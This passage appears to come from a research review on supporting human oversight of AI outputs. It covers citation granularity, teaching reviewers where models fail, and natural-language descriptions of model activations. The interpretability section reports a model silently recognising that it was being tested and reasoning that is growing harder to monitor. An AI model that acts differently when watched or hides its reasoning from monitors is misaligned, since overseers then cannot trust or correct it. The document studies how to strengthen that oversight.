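An AI judge scored the citations on precision, the share of cited blocks that were relevant, and recall, which measured how fully the cited text supported the statement. F1 combines the two:

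F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best block size was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 it was four or eight sentences. Moving from the smallest size to the best raised F1 by 2% to 97% (median 40%) but barely changed the correctness of the answers.

The scoring probably exaggerates this benefit, because a block counts as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. If 30% of the cited sentences are relevant and they are scattered at random, precision is 0.30 when the model cites each sentence separately, but 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76 when it cites the same sentences in blocks of four. Relevant sentences usually occur close together, so the real increase would be smaller.

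The researchers reply that this problem doesn't affect recall, and that recall usually fell at the largest block size. That drop shows only that blocks can be too large. The better evidence that single sentences are too small is that recall for the two largest models peaked at eight-sentence blocks when statements cited 16 to 31 sentences.

Nobody measured how well people could check these citations. Still, the results weaken the usual argument for citing single sentences, which assumes the model will pick a good one. When the models cited 8 to 15 separate sentences for a statement, they cited about nine on average, and only 30–39% were relevant. While labelling a sample by hand, the researchers often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and had to search for the relevant part in blocks of 16 or more sentences. They describe this as an impression, not a result. Their impression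 fits the study by González and colleagues, where people reading on screen were about equally accurate with a sentence and with a passage.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Overseers can also learn in advance which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. The unit of explanation is then a whole category of tasks, such as linear equations in one variable. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a category is worth teaching:

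coverage = wrong answers in the category / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the category / right answers in the category

If a model makes 200 errors, and 50 of them fall in a category where it also gives 100 right answers, that category has a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 0.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five categories with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Stronger models may therefore have fewer simple error patterns to teach overseers.

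In the experiment, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting when it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). An earlier study that taught similar patterns found no improvement in the accuracy of people working with the model.

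Some of this improvement could come from seeing the questions twice, because no comparison group repeated them without the lesson. People also applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios.

Participants also never had to judge a particular answer, so the study did not measure how often they caught errors. If a category has an error ratio of 0.5, someone who rejects every answer in it rejects two right answers for each wrong one. Knowing the category can help a reviewer decide where to look harder, but they still have to examine the answer.

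### Reading a model's internal activity

Outputs and written reasoning may become less useful to overseers as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can improve safety sooner. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

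One response is to translate a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method in which a model answers free-form questions about another model's activations.

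These descriptions can name an idea that does not appear in the model's output. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model had not written this. For an overseer, such a description is like a concept-level explanation that is not limited to a fixed list of concepts.

A description can be false even if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple classifiers trained on the activations were better at recognising each activation's type. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model has read, and further training did not make these errors less frequent.

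Other evidence can support a particular reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that signs of evaluation awareness changed as expected when researchers made test prompts more realistic or directly altered the model's activations. A single description without such checks is much weaker evidence.

Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. In a published test, AI agents given descriptions of activations investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without them. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions would help human overseers catch more errors, and fluent but false descriptions could mislead overseers as written justifications do.

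### Design implications

The status column in this table marks each choice as tested directly with people, extrapolated from a different task or outcome, or conjectural, meaning that none of the cited studies tested it.

| Design choice | Result behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Show evidence beside factual claims | Evidence sentences raised the catch rate in the study by González and colleagues | Directly tested on short spoken answers |
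| Show arguments for competing answers | Recchia and colleagues: people did better when the model was wrong | Directly tested, in an exploratory analysis |
| Don't use reviewers' confidence to judge whether a review worked | Dissanayake and colleagues: confidence was high in 34 of 43 misses | Directly tested on short programs |
| Let citations cover a few connected sentences | Wang, Zhang and colleagues: an AI judge usually scored blocks of 4–8 sentences highest | Extrapolated to human checking |
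| Teach reviewers a model's common failures | Stringham and colleagues: 18 of 20 people predicted failures better | Extrapolated from predicting errors to catching them |
| List the requirements that no test has covered | Dissanayake and colleagues: 30 of 35 people's revealing checks led them to recognise the defect | Conjecture |
| Ask critics for an input that makes the program fail | *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*: critics report imaginary bugs | Conjecture |
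| Plant known errors in reviewers' work | Dissanayake and colleagues: people caught more defects just after a visible failure | Conjecture |
| Use descriptions of internal activity only as leads | *From Correlation to Cause*: false claims persisted through training | Conjecture |

Asking critics for an input that makes the program fail looks promising because a reviewer can run the program on that input and see whether the complaint is true. This would make critiques easy to check, which should reduce overreliance according to the cost-benefit account. This approach would work less well for a legal opinion or a research plan, where no quick test exists.

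Making reviewers decide before they see the model's answer may not prevent wrong answers from swaying them. Participants in both of Recchia's experiments decided first, and many still moved towards the model's wrong answers.

Planted errors would also let an organisation estimate its reviewers' catch rate, which is otherwise difficult when real errors are rare. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on which errors were planted. In the coding study, the estimated catch rate would have been 75% if only the easiest defect had been planted and 8% if only the hardest had been.
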